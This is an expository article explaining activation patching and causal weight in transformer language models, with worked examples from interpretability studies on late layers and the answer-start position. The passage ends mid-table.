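# Why late layers and the first answer tokens carry so much causal weight in language models

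## How a language model arrives at the first word of an answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the open model GPT-J-6B continues with three tokens, "New", "York" and "City". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to illustrate an experiment. At each of its 28 layers, GPT-J-6B holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for the word "in". Pal and colleagues copied one of these vectors into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt similar to "Tell me something about", replacing the vector for that prompt's last word at the same layer. When this works, the second run also continues with "New York City".

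Transplanting one vector at one place in the network can sometimes transfer a whole answer. On ordinary text, the transplanted vector produced the correct token after the next one in just over 48% of cases at the best layer, and only when the researchers replaced the generic prompt with one they had trained for the purpose. Guessing from the frequency of word pairs is right about 20% of the time.

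Much of the evidence about where a language model forms its answer comes from swaps of this kind. The swaps that most often change the answer tend to be in the late layers, roughly the last third of the network, at the position where the answer begins. Meng, Bau and colleagues found such a site in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and called it unsurprising (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). Some of the effect follows from how the network is wired. Some may reflect where models bring information together, and some may come from how researchers measure the effect. Separating these explanations requires a fairly exact understanding of how the network works.

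### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Different models split text differently, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one layer and one position is a state.

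A layer contains two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions: it compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier position and from the current one, and the better the match, the more of that position's "value" vector it adds. The feed-forward block then transforms what has accumulated at each position separately. For layer l and position i, the update is

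h(l, i) = h(l−1, i) + a(l, i) + m(l, i)

where h(l, i) is the state after layer l. The attention block computes its contribution a(l, i) from the states h(l−1, 1) up to h(l−1, i). The feed-forward block computes m(l, i) from h(l−1, i) + a(l, i), which means from this position alone. The equation leaves out some rescaling steps, and models differ in the details. In the Pythia models, for example, both blocks read the previous state at the same time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list newer variants of both blocks in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3; these change what happens inside a block and leave the addition as it is.

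Each layer only adds to the state, so the state after the last layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks. A model with 34 layers has 68 such outputs, one from the attention block and one from the feed-forward block in each layer. Feed-forward blocks use only information from their own position, so information moves between positions only through attention, and only from earlier positions to later ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attention at a given layer can draw on other positions only at the same depth. A result computed at position 5 in layer 30 can therefore reach position 6 in layer 31 at the earliest.

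After the last layer comes the output step. The model normalises the final state, multiplies it by a matrix W that yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h(L, T)))

The readout is h(L, T), the state at the last layer L and the last position T. The model produces a prediction at every position, but only the prediction at the last position determines how the text continues. Under greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token, appends it to the input and runs again, so generating "New York City" takes three runs, one per token.

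### The grid of states

All these states form a grid. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) draws one for Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google chat model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per state. Each column is a token of the prompt, ordered from left to right. Each row is a layer, with the embeddings at the bottom and the last layer at the top, so a prompt of ten tokens has 340 states above the embedding row. Information can only move straight up a column along the residual stream, or up and to the right through attention. An edit to one cell can therefore change only cells in higher rows, in the same column or further right. The model produces the next token from the state in the top right-hand corner.

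Depth is the distance up the grid. Layer 25 of 34 is at 74% depth, and the late layers in this model begin at about layer 23.

Zahedi and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They then copied single cells into this run from a run with Oakland in place of Dallas. Copying the cell of the city token changed the answer at any layer up to 24, but not from layer 25 on. Copying the cell of the last token, "is", changed the answer only from layer 25 on. The answer therefore depended more on the Dallas column through layer 24 and more on the last column after that. Copying the topmost cell of the last column was bound to change the answer, because the output step uses only that cell. But the architecture would have allowed this shift between columns to happen much earlier or later, and only an experiment on the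 trained model could show where it happens.

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) found a similar takeover when models answered questions about short stories. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, a patch at the last position after layer 27 (84% of the depth) made the model give the other prompt's answer with more than 80% of the normal probability. The paper compares such a patch to hard-coding the other prompt's output.

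### The answer-start position and the first answer token

The answer-start position is the last position before the answer, not the first token of the answer. In the Madison Square Garden prompt, it holds the word "in", and the model computes the first answer token, "New", from the final state at that position. Once the model has written "New", the token gets the next column to the right, and every later position can read from it.

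Papers are not always precise about which token position they measure. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to keep to a requested length, places one of its measurements at the "first generated token" but describes the model as having processed the whole prompt and written no content. That description fits the answer-start position. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) patches the last prompt position and correctly describes it as the place where the first output token originates. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) deliberately uses only the last prompt position, partly to avoid states that the model's own output has already influenced.

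The difference matters because writing a token lets the result of the late layers reach the early ones, which cannot happen within a single run. The written token enters the next run as an embedding and passes through every layer. At the answer-start position, "New" is still one candidate with a certain probability. Once written, it is part of the input at the next position, just like the words of the question.

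The transplanted Madison Square Garden state can influence "York" in two ways. First, it makes the model write "New", which makes "York" likely in almost any text. Second, later positions can attend to the column that received the state, in the layers above the transplant. A higher transplant leaves fewer layers for this second route, and a transplant into the last layer can act only through the token the model writes.

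Pal and colleagues' results fit that account. Accuracy was highest at the last layer for the immediate next token, but in the middle layers for the tokens after it when the trained prompt was used. Pal and colleagues supplied the correct earlier words before testing each later one, so the mid-layer peak probably reflects information that later positions read from the transplanted state, beyond what could be predicted from the word "New".

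A single state can also redirect a much longer output. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) told LLaMA 3.1 8B to answer school arithmetic problems without showing any steps. The model gets 8.7% of the problems right this way. They then replaced the state at the final prompt position with a state from a run in which the same model had reasoned through the same problem in writing. About 30% of the patches in the late layers led to the right final answer, and in some patched runs the model wrote out full reasoning although the prompt had forbidden it. Part of the effect comes simply from disturbing the state, because 20.7% of the successful patches still led to the right answer when the researchers replaced them with random vectors of equal length.

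In chat models, the prompt usually ends with a formatting token. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a common template in which every prompt closes with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. This token is the same in every conversation, so any information in its states that is specific to the question must have come through attention. The answer may start well after the end of the prompt, because the model may first write a stock phrase or a thousand tokens of reasoning. In that case, an experiment that patches the end of the prompt does not test the position where the answer starts.

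### Measuring causal weight

To say that late states carry a lot of causal weight, one needs a unit. The standard experiment, activation patching, takes three runs. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome). The first run, on the Eiffel Tower prompt, is the source. The second, on the Colosseum prompt, is the base. The third repeats the base run with one internal state or contribution replaced by its value from the source run. Then

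causal weight = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Each term is the same output score, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", measured in one of the three runs. The denominator is the total effect, or how much the score changes when the entire prompt is replaced. Causal weight is therefore the share of the total effect that the patch reproduces. At 0 the patch does not change the score, and at 1 it changes the score as much as replacing the entire prompt does. The ratio can also be negative. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, computes it for each layer and position and treats negative values as signs of states that work against the correct answer.

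Meng and colleagues obscured the subject of each of 1,000 factual statements given to GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 (31% of the depth) raised the probability by an average of 8.7 points, or 47% of the average drop.

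Causal weights at different cells do not add up to 1. In the Dallas example, copying the city cell at layer 10 changes the answer, and so does copying it at layer 20, because the same information passes through both. A high weight means that the cell held the information that distinguishes the two prompts, in a form the rest of the network could use. The model may have computed that information many layers earlier, or in another column.

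The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying a state from an intact run into a damaged one tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the damaged run into the intact one tests whether the state is necessary. If a model stored the same fact in two places, patching either place could restore the behaviour in the damaged run, but patching only one might not disrupt it in the intact run.

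### Tools that intervene and tools that read

Patching is an intervention in which researchers change the computation and record the effect. Whole-state patching replaces everything that has accumulated in a cell, while component patching replaces only what one attention or feed-forward block adds there. Attention removal is another intervention, in which researchers block the links that carry information from one position to another and check whether the model still gives the same answer. In related experiments, they skip whole layers.

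Lenses read a model's intermediate states without changing them. The logit lens applies the output step to an intermediate state to show which token the model would predict if the network ended there. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens ranks tokens by the average effect that a state has on present and future outputs. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens on prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in" and followed each token of the answer, "New York City", through the layers.

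A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal states. It only reads those states, so a successful probe shows that they contain the information but not whether the model uses it.

On the Dallas question, Zahedi and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to detect "Texas" both at the city token and, from layer 23, at the last token. When they replaced the state's name with another at the city token in layer 21, the model answered with the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of questions. But the same kind of swap at the last token had this effect in at most 8%. For Dallas, changing "Texas" to "California" at the last token made the model answer "California" rather than the state's capital.

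## What the architecture guarantees before any experiment

In the Dallas example, the city token would matter at the bottom of the network and the last token at the top in any model wired this way, even one with random weights. The experiment's finding was that the takeover happens at layer 25.

### The edges of the grid

Several facts about the grid follow directly from the rule by which each layer updates a state.

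The output step uses only the readout, which is the last layer's state at the last position. If a patch replaces the readout in the base run with its value from the source run, the output becomes the source run's output, so the patch reproduces the total effect exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) state this as a proposition in *Whose Effect Is It?* and verify it in the proof checker Lean.

Patching the readout makes the output distribution identical to the source run's, so every score that compares outputs must show complete recovery. This includes the three that Zhang and Nanda compared: the probability of the correct answer, the difference between two logits, and the distance between whole output distributions. These scores can disagree for patches lower in the network.

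The last layer's states at earlier positions have no effect on the next token. A state can influence another position only through a higher layer's attention block, and there is no higher layer. Swapping all of these states at once would leave the next token's probabilities unchanged. They cannot affect later tokens either, because the last layer's attention takes its keys and values from the layer below. An earlier position's state one layer down can affect the next token only through the last layer's attention block.

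Because attention at each position uses only the current and earlier tokens, two prompts that first differ at the eighth token have identical states in the first seven columns of the grid, and swapping those states has no effect. The last column, where the answer starts, is the only one whose states can depend on the whole prompt, although in the lowest layers they may hold little more than the column's own token.

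### From zero to the total effect

Suppose that both prompts end in the same token, as the Dallas and Oakland prompts do, and as chat prompts do when they close with a fixed marker. Below the first layer, the last column holds only that token's embedding, which is the same in both runs. (In models such as GPT-2, which add a position vector, the prompts must also be equally long.) Patching there therefore changes nothing, while patching at the top of the column reproduces the total effect. The causal weight of whole-state patching at the answer-start position must start at 0 at the bottom and reach 1 at the top, whatever the model has learned. Meng and colleagues were therefore right to call their late site unsurprising.

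When the prompts differ in only one token, the causal weight in that token's column has the opposite endpoints. It starts at 1 because swapping the token's embedding is the same as changing the prompt, and it ends at 0 because the last layer's state there cannot affect the answer. In between, the effect has to pass to the column that produces the answer, possibly through other columns.

The architecture doesn't determine the shape of the curve, which can climb slowly or jump within one layer, and can dip below 0 or overshoot 1 on the way. But any change in the curve from one layer to the next must come from what attention brings into the last position at that layer. To see why, compare a patch at the last position after layer l−1 with a patch there after layer l. In the first case, layer l still has to run, with the source run's state at the last position and the base run's states everywhere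 else. If its attention block produced the same output at the last position as in the source run, the feed-forward block would too, because it uses only its own position, and the two patches would have identical effects.

The feed-forward blocks at the answer-start position could do much of the computation that turns "Texas" into "Austin" without causing any step in the curve. So the jump at layer 25 in the Dallas example marks the point where enough information had arrived to change the answer, but it doesn't show where the model computed that answer.

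### Complete and partial cuts

For the cells away from the edges, which are most of them, Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish complete cuts from partial ones. They define a cut as a set of cells whose states fix the output, given only what both runs share, such as the weights. If the prompts have equal length and their tokens line up, all the positions in one layer form a complete cut. The readout alone is also a complete cut. Patching a complete cut gives exactly the total effect, by the same argument as before. A partial cut contains only some of a layer's positions, so the output still depends on the others. Most published maps patch one position at a time, so nearly every cell in them is a partial cut.

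The paper's running example is a film review: "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". In the other version, the reviewer finds the film vile and hates it. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has 24 layers, and the score is the log odds of "terrible" over "great". Patching all positions at layer 2 (the third layer, since the paper counts from 0) changes the score by the total effect. Patching only the adjective, or only the verb, changes it about half as much because the output still depends on the other word, which is unchanged from the original review, so the smaller effect doesn't mean that the model partly ignored the patched word.

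In the interior of the grid, a partial cut can also give more than the total effect, because the patched run mixes states from two inputs and the mixture can push the output further than either input would. On the same kind of review in Pythia-410m, whole-state patches at the adjective and verb together reached 120% and 122% of the total effect at layers 14 and 15 of 24. This happened in only one of the seven models that Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this way.

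Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) report a sharper case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, although they used it for another purpose. They gave GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary". They then patched in states from the same sentence with the first two names swapped. The right continuation is still "Mary", so replacing the whole input changes almost nothing. But replacing the state at the last position after layer 8 (75% of the depth) lowered the model's preference for Mary over John by 123.6% on average, enough to reverse it. By that layer, the state contains a signal for whether to avoid the first or the second name. Later attention heads apply this signal to a sentence with the names in the other order, so they copy the wrong one.

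The effect must return to about zero at the readout, since both complete runs favour "Mary". So the curve at the answer-start position begins and ends near zero, with a large effect in between. A researcher who patched only the readout would have missed the large effect.

### Why layers cannot be added up

As the Dallas example showed, causal weights cannot be meaningfully added across layers, because each state contains the earlier ones. In the film review, whole-state patching of the word "sweet" gives 0.50 of the total effect at layer 2 and 0.54 at layer 8. Adding these to get 1.04 would suggest that this one word accounts for the entire answer, when the verb accounts for about half of it.

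The effects of patching individual components do not add up either. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with an invented two-layer circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". In a run on random words, restoring only the neuron's output fully recovers "Prize", because that output comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel". Restoring only the head's output has no effect. Damaging either component in an intact run shows that both are necessary, so the whole effect could be attributed to each.

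Of these two directions, restoring favours late components because of how the experiment works. The last component on the path carries the results of everything before it, so it can appear to have done the computation even if the early head did the difficult part.

Real models also have redundant ways to retrieve a fact. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that have to process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B can state a fact about the person. A set usually contained several layers with gaps between them. For most facts, they also found at least one deeper and longer set that was sufficient. If either of two sets is sufficient, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between their layers.

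### When a part has a larger effect than the whole

So far every patch has copied a whole state or the whole output of a block. Researchers often want to copy only part of a state, such as the part that encodes sentiment. A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which part to copy. If Δ is the source state minus the base state, a whole-state patch adds Δ to the base state. In its simplest form, DAS adds only (d·Δ)d, the component of Δ along a unit vector d, and trains d so that the patched model gives the source prompt's answer.

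One direction in a state can have a larger effect than the whole state. On the film review, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the learned direction at the readout of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the score by 3.0 times the total effect, whereas the whole state at that site moves it by exactly the total effect.

For small changes, moving a state by a vector v changes the score by w·v, where w is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If we split Δ into perpendicular parts, their effects therefore add up, to first order, to the effect of Δ, which is not true of the effects of layers. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of Δ moves the score in the opposite direction.

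Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example in two dimensions. Let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole-state patch raises the score by 1. Let d point halfway in angle between the two vectors. Patching only along d moves the state by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the score by 1.207. This patch shifts the second coordinate, even though the two inputs do not differ there. The remainder of Δ, about (0.146, −0.354), would undo that shift and lower the score by 0.207.

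The wider the angle θ between w and Δ, the more there is to gain. When all pairs of prompts share one such direction w, the largest possible effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½ · (1 + 1/cos θ)

In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle at the readout was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives about 3.3. Most of the difference between two readouts has little to do with the choice between those two answers, which leaves plenty of room for a learned direction.

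The network sets this upper limit, but the training objective determines how close a direction gets to it. The usual objective, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the source answer even after the patch has matched the source run. Across fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, directions trained this way exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction could exceed it. The excess persisted on new sentences, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the same initial directions to match the total effect, the results were a median of 3% away from it.

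The discrepancy can be even larger inside the network. The values below are for the film review, expressed as multiples of the total effect. The whole-state column gives the cell's effect in its most favourable setting, either alone or on top of a patch to one other region of the same layer. For the last column, the researchers held all later attention weights at their values from the unpatched run.

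| Cell patched | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction, attention held |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1 (exact) | 2.98 | 2.98 |

By layer 10 (46% of the depth), the verb's position contributes little, because most of its information has already moved to later positions. Patching the learned direction there still moves the answer by 0.86, but almost all of this effect disappears when attention is held fixed. The patch works by making later positions attend to a word that would otherwise get little attention.

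Across six small models, the learned direction moved the answer more than the whole state did at 16,489 of 18,221 cells. At 4,300 cells it moved the answer, mostly by small amounts, even though the whole state had no significant positive effect. Evidence from inside larger models is thin, since the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were mapped on only three tasks, and none of the models had been instruction-tuned. Still, a map of learned effects can make causal weight look more widespread than it is. Measuring what the network itself sends through a cell requires patching the whole state at that cell.

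### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues had described a related problem three years earlier. Their first example is a toy network that turns an input x into the three numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which is simply x. The first number has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 in normal runs, but would affect the output if it were not. Suppose we patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two numbers. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, just as if the input had changed. Yet the third number, which carries the signal in every normal run, is unchanged. The patch used a difference in the first number, which the output ignores, to activate a normally inactive pathway through the second.

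They reported the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Replacing all the hidden activations of the layer 8 feed-forward block at the last position strengthened the preference for Mary by 8%. Replacing them only along a learned direction weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the component of the direction that cannot reach the output, the effect fell to 13.5%. They could find such a direction even after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the block had learned to represent the order of the names. They called the result an interpretability illusion.

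In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the label "illusion". Their best argument is that the removal test also fails the direction of the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Without the component that the output ignores, a patch from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also objected to the measure, since a 46.7% shift in preference changed the model's actual choice in only 4.2% of cases. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues argued that such a direction may only return the one answer it was trained on. They saw effects of this kind as facts about the geometry of the network, and thought well-supported cases would be interesting evidence of latent structure.

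Wu and colleagues seem right about the toy network, and the removal test alone cannot separate genuine directions from spurious ones. But the comparison with the whole block does not depend on that test. The two groups also agree on the main fact about GPT-2. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues could control the order of the names through the residual stream in about 70% of cases and through the feed-forward block in about 4%, and they concluded that the block carries hardly any of this information. The two groups still disagree mainly about what to call a direction that changes the output anyway.

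Comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state does not settle that question. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the contested direction in the toy network has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not flag it. Conversely, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that weakened the preference for Mary more than the whole state did (140.7% against 123.6%), yet they accepted it as faithful after several further tests. They recommend learning directions in the residual stream, where no earlier block at that position can bypass the patch, and using other methods to check what a direction does.

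## What activation patching shows about layers and positions

Many patching studies build on the map of GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Their method, causal tracing, restores single states in a run after noise is added to the subject. The map showed an unsurprising late site at the last token of the prompt and a new early site in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the early site is at "Needle" and the late site is at "downtown", where the model has to produce "Seattle". Restoring the early-site state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise.

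Meng and colleagues also patched the two kinds of block separately. At the early site, restoring only feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. They then restored a state at the subject's last token while holding the feed-forward blocks above it at their noisy values. Restoring states from the lowest layers no longer had an effect, but states from higher layers kept most of theirs. This difference between layers did not appear when they held the attention blocks at their noisy values instead. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position.

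If so, much of the late site's causal weight comes from information the model looked up elsewhere. Any model would have a late site, but the architecture doesn't force a peak in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, so the early site is more informative about what GPT-2 XL has learned.

### One prompt's question, another prompt's story

Meng's map shows that the last position matters in the late layers, but it doesn't show what that position holds at each layer before them. Variengien and Winsor studied this with 15 retrieval tasks, including question answering, translation and code. Each prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about it.

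Suppose the source prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the base prompt asks for the main character in a story about Bob, who is in Paris. Both prompts end with "The answer is". The researchers copy the whole state at the last position from the source run into the base run. If the patch makes no difference, the model outputs "Bob". If the patch transfers the source prompt's answer, the model outputs "Valencia". The model could also output "Paris", which neither prompt would produce by itself, because it answers the source prompt's question about the base prompt's story.

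All three kinds of answer occur, at different depths. Variengien and Winsor mark the boundaries with three limit layers. L1 is the last layer at which the base prompt's answer keeps more than 80% of its normal probability. L2 is the layer at which the mixed answer is most probable, and L3 is the first layer at which the source prompt's answer passes 80%. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, they are:

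| Limit layer | Depth | Answer in the example | Question from | Story from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = 13 | 41% | "Bob" | Base | Base |
| L2 = 16 | 50% | "Paris" | Source | Base |
| L3 = 27 | 84% | "Valencia" | Source | Source |

At layer 16, the source run's last position holds a representation of the question but not yet the answer. The patch copies this representation into a run whose other columns all contain the story about Bob. The layers above the patch then work as usual, and their attention blocks retrieve the answer that fits the question, Paris, from the earlier columns. By layer 27, the source run has already retrieved "Valencia", so the patch copies the answer itself.

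The architecture guarantees only the first and last rows of the table. As the patch moved up the network, the output could have changed directly from "Bob" to "Valencia", with no depth at which the patch carried the question but not its answer. The mixed answer shows that this model retrieves the answer in the upper half of the network. The usual measure of causal weight can miss a changed answer, because a researcher who tracked only the probability of "Valencia" would conclude that the patch at layer 16 did almost nothing.

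The accuracy of the mixed answer jumps from chance to the model's normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model works out the question over several layers at the question's own tokens, and that attention moves the result to the last position at layer 15. Like the jump in the Dallas example, this one probably marks the layer where information reaches the last position.

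The pattern is widespread. Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters and kept the 106 model-task pairs in which the model was reliably right. In 98 of them, patching the best layer gave the mixed answer at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives a correct answer. Patching even worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched state seems to encode what the question means. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task, where the large models did not show the effect. In Llama 2 70B, the best layer was between 39 and 43 on every task, about halfway through its 80 layers.

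In Pythia-2.8b, the effects and attention patterns of the late components differed by less than 12% between a patched run and an ordinary prompt with the same question and story. But different prompts relied on different components. One attention head in layer 22, for example, contributed to the answer only when the city was Cusco. It is therefore fair to say that the late layers as a group retrieve the answer, but they may not contain a single retrieval mechanism. Variengien and Winsor also used these patches to make models ignore distracting instructions.

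### Choosing an answer and producing it

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, found a similar division of labour with a different kind of patch. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts containing a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", followed by an instruction either to answer from the statement or to ignore it. At the last position, they copied only the outputs of attention blocks.

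Minder and colleagues could switch the model between "London" and "Paris" by copying only the outputs of layers 12 to 16 (38% to 50% of the depth). Yet the probability of "London", as read from the intermediate states, stayed low until after layer 24 (75%). They could not effectively transfer an answer between prompts with the same instruction without including layer 24. The middle layers seem to determine which source the model uses, and layer 24 then retrieves the answer from that source. Whole-state patching is guaranteed to transfer the output at the final layer, but that guarantee cannot explain this result because the researchers copied the outputs of only some blocks.

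Multiple-choice questions also involve two steps, since the model has to find the right option and then give its letter. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, patched whole states at the last position between two versions of the same question, with the options reordered so that the correct letter changed. In three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, they found that one to three layers selected the answer. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, the key layer was 24 for both a hard benchmark and a trivial task in which the prompt states the answer. The paper calls these layers "middle", though layer 24, at 75% of the depth, is in the last third of the network.

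They then patched attention and feed-forward outputs separately. The change came mainly from the attention block of layer 24, and within it from a single head. Later layers mostly raised the score of the letter the model had already selected. The feed-forward blocks raised the scores of all four letters about equally, so they had little effect on which letter the model chose.

The key layer depends on how the two prompts differ. When the source prompt labelled its options Q, Z, R and X instead of A, B, C and D, patches transferred the new letter reliably only from layer 29 (91%). Layer 29 was also key when one prompt used letters and the other numerals, with the correct option in the same place. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the correct option's place in the list and layer 29 encodes its symbol. A patch can only reveal information that differs between the two prompts,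 so the layer where Olmo appears to decide is 24 when the options are shuffled and 29 when the labels change.

In these examples, the computation at the last position mostly retrieves information from elsewhere. Arithmetic on months and weekdays is different. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. They used distributed alignment search to learn subspaces of the state, of at most 16 dimensions, that separately carry the starting month, the offset ("six") and the result.

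The offset reached the last position at layer 15 of 32 (47%). Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18 (56%), the researchers could swap either the month or the offset with more than 95% success. The block apparently combined the two inputs, because just after it, success for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the result now worked nearly every time.

Feucht and colleagues found this change by patching the inputs and the result separately. Patching the whole state could not have shown it, because feed-forward blocks at the patched position cause no step in the resulting curve.

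Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that learned parts of a state can have larger effects than the network itself produces, so the finding needs support from other tests. Feucht and colleagues provide several. A patch from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the fourteenth month if one keeps counting past December. On questions about months, such patches worked about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. Patches from questions about months into sums produced the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. Switching off 28 neurons in the feed-forward block of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

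The model adds 6 and 8 a little past the middle of the network, and later layers turn 14 into "February". On questions that the model answered wrongly, such as the month twenty months after October, 63% of patches into a sum still produced the correct total. In those cases, the model had added correctly but converted the total into the wrong month. How it does this conversion is still unknown.

### Whole states against single components

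Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the effects of whole-state and component patches in one experiment. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was told to complete phrases such as "The capital of France is" with a single word and not to use the obvious one. The source run used the same prompt without the prohibition.

Rana patched 250 prompts at the answer-start position. The table shows how much a whole-state patch raised the probability of the forbidden word in the half of the prompts where the model had obeyed. The layers run from 0 to 27.

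| Layer patched | Rise in probability |
|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 |
| 18–25 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| 26 | 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.38 |

By contrast, copying the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by at most 0.10.

Layer 27 is the last layer, so patching there must reproduce the total effect. The table's largest value, 0.38, is therefore the average difference that the prohibition makes in these prompts. The values for earlier layers are more informative. By layer 25, the last position carried less than a fifth of the total effect, so most of the prohibition's influence reached that position in the last two layers, much later than in the other tasks.

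No single attention output has a large effect because copying one leaves in place everything the other layers have written in response to the prohibition. The state after layer 26 includes the outputs of 54 blocks, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.10 mostly reflects how much each patch replaces. Rana calculated how much each block added to the final score, but did not patch feed-forward outputs. Among prompts where the forbidden word was very likely to begin with, the last feed-forward block added 12.4 logits to that word's score when the model disobeyed and 9.7 when it obeyed. The corresponding difference for the attention block was only 0.4.

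Whole-state patches lowered the probability of the forbidden word by up to 0.15 in the prompts where the model had disobeyed. Naming the word had made the model more likely to say it.

Confusing the two kinds of patch can lead to mistakes in either direction. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) swapped whole states between sentences that use a word such as "bank" in different senses. In the late layers of three models, about 95% of the ten most probable next tokens followed the swapped state. They present this as causal evidence that late states determine the output. But if the swap is at the position where the model makes its prediction, as such a high figure implies, the figure must reach 100% at the last layer in any model. Their figures for the middle layers, about 66% to 79% for words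 with unrelated meanings, are better evidence of what the models have learned.

*For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) compared sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was able to pass the exam" and "John studied hard, yet he was unable to pass the exam", and asked LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct to supply "able" or "unable". Patches at "so" or "yet" changed the answer in the early and middle layers. Whole-state patches at the last token changed it from about layer 15 of 32 onward. This is the same shift to the last token as in the Dallas example, though the test set had only 30 sentence pairs.

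Replacing the whole state at the last token after the final layer always replaces the model's next-token prediction. Bhattacharyya and Wein's conclusion that the higher layers are passive, and that swapping their activations cannot reverse the answer, therefore cannot be true of whole states at that position. It may be true of attention outputs, whose patches had an effect mainly in the middle layers.

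The results at the endpoints are guaranteed, but the studies differ in how late the information needed for the prediction reaches the last position. The depths below are approximate because some papers count layers from 0.

| Task and model | What the last position acquires | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
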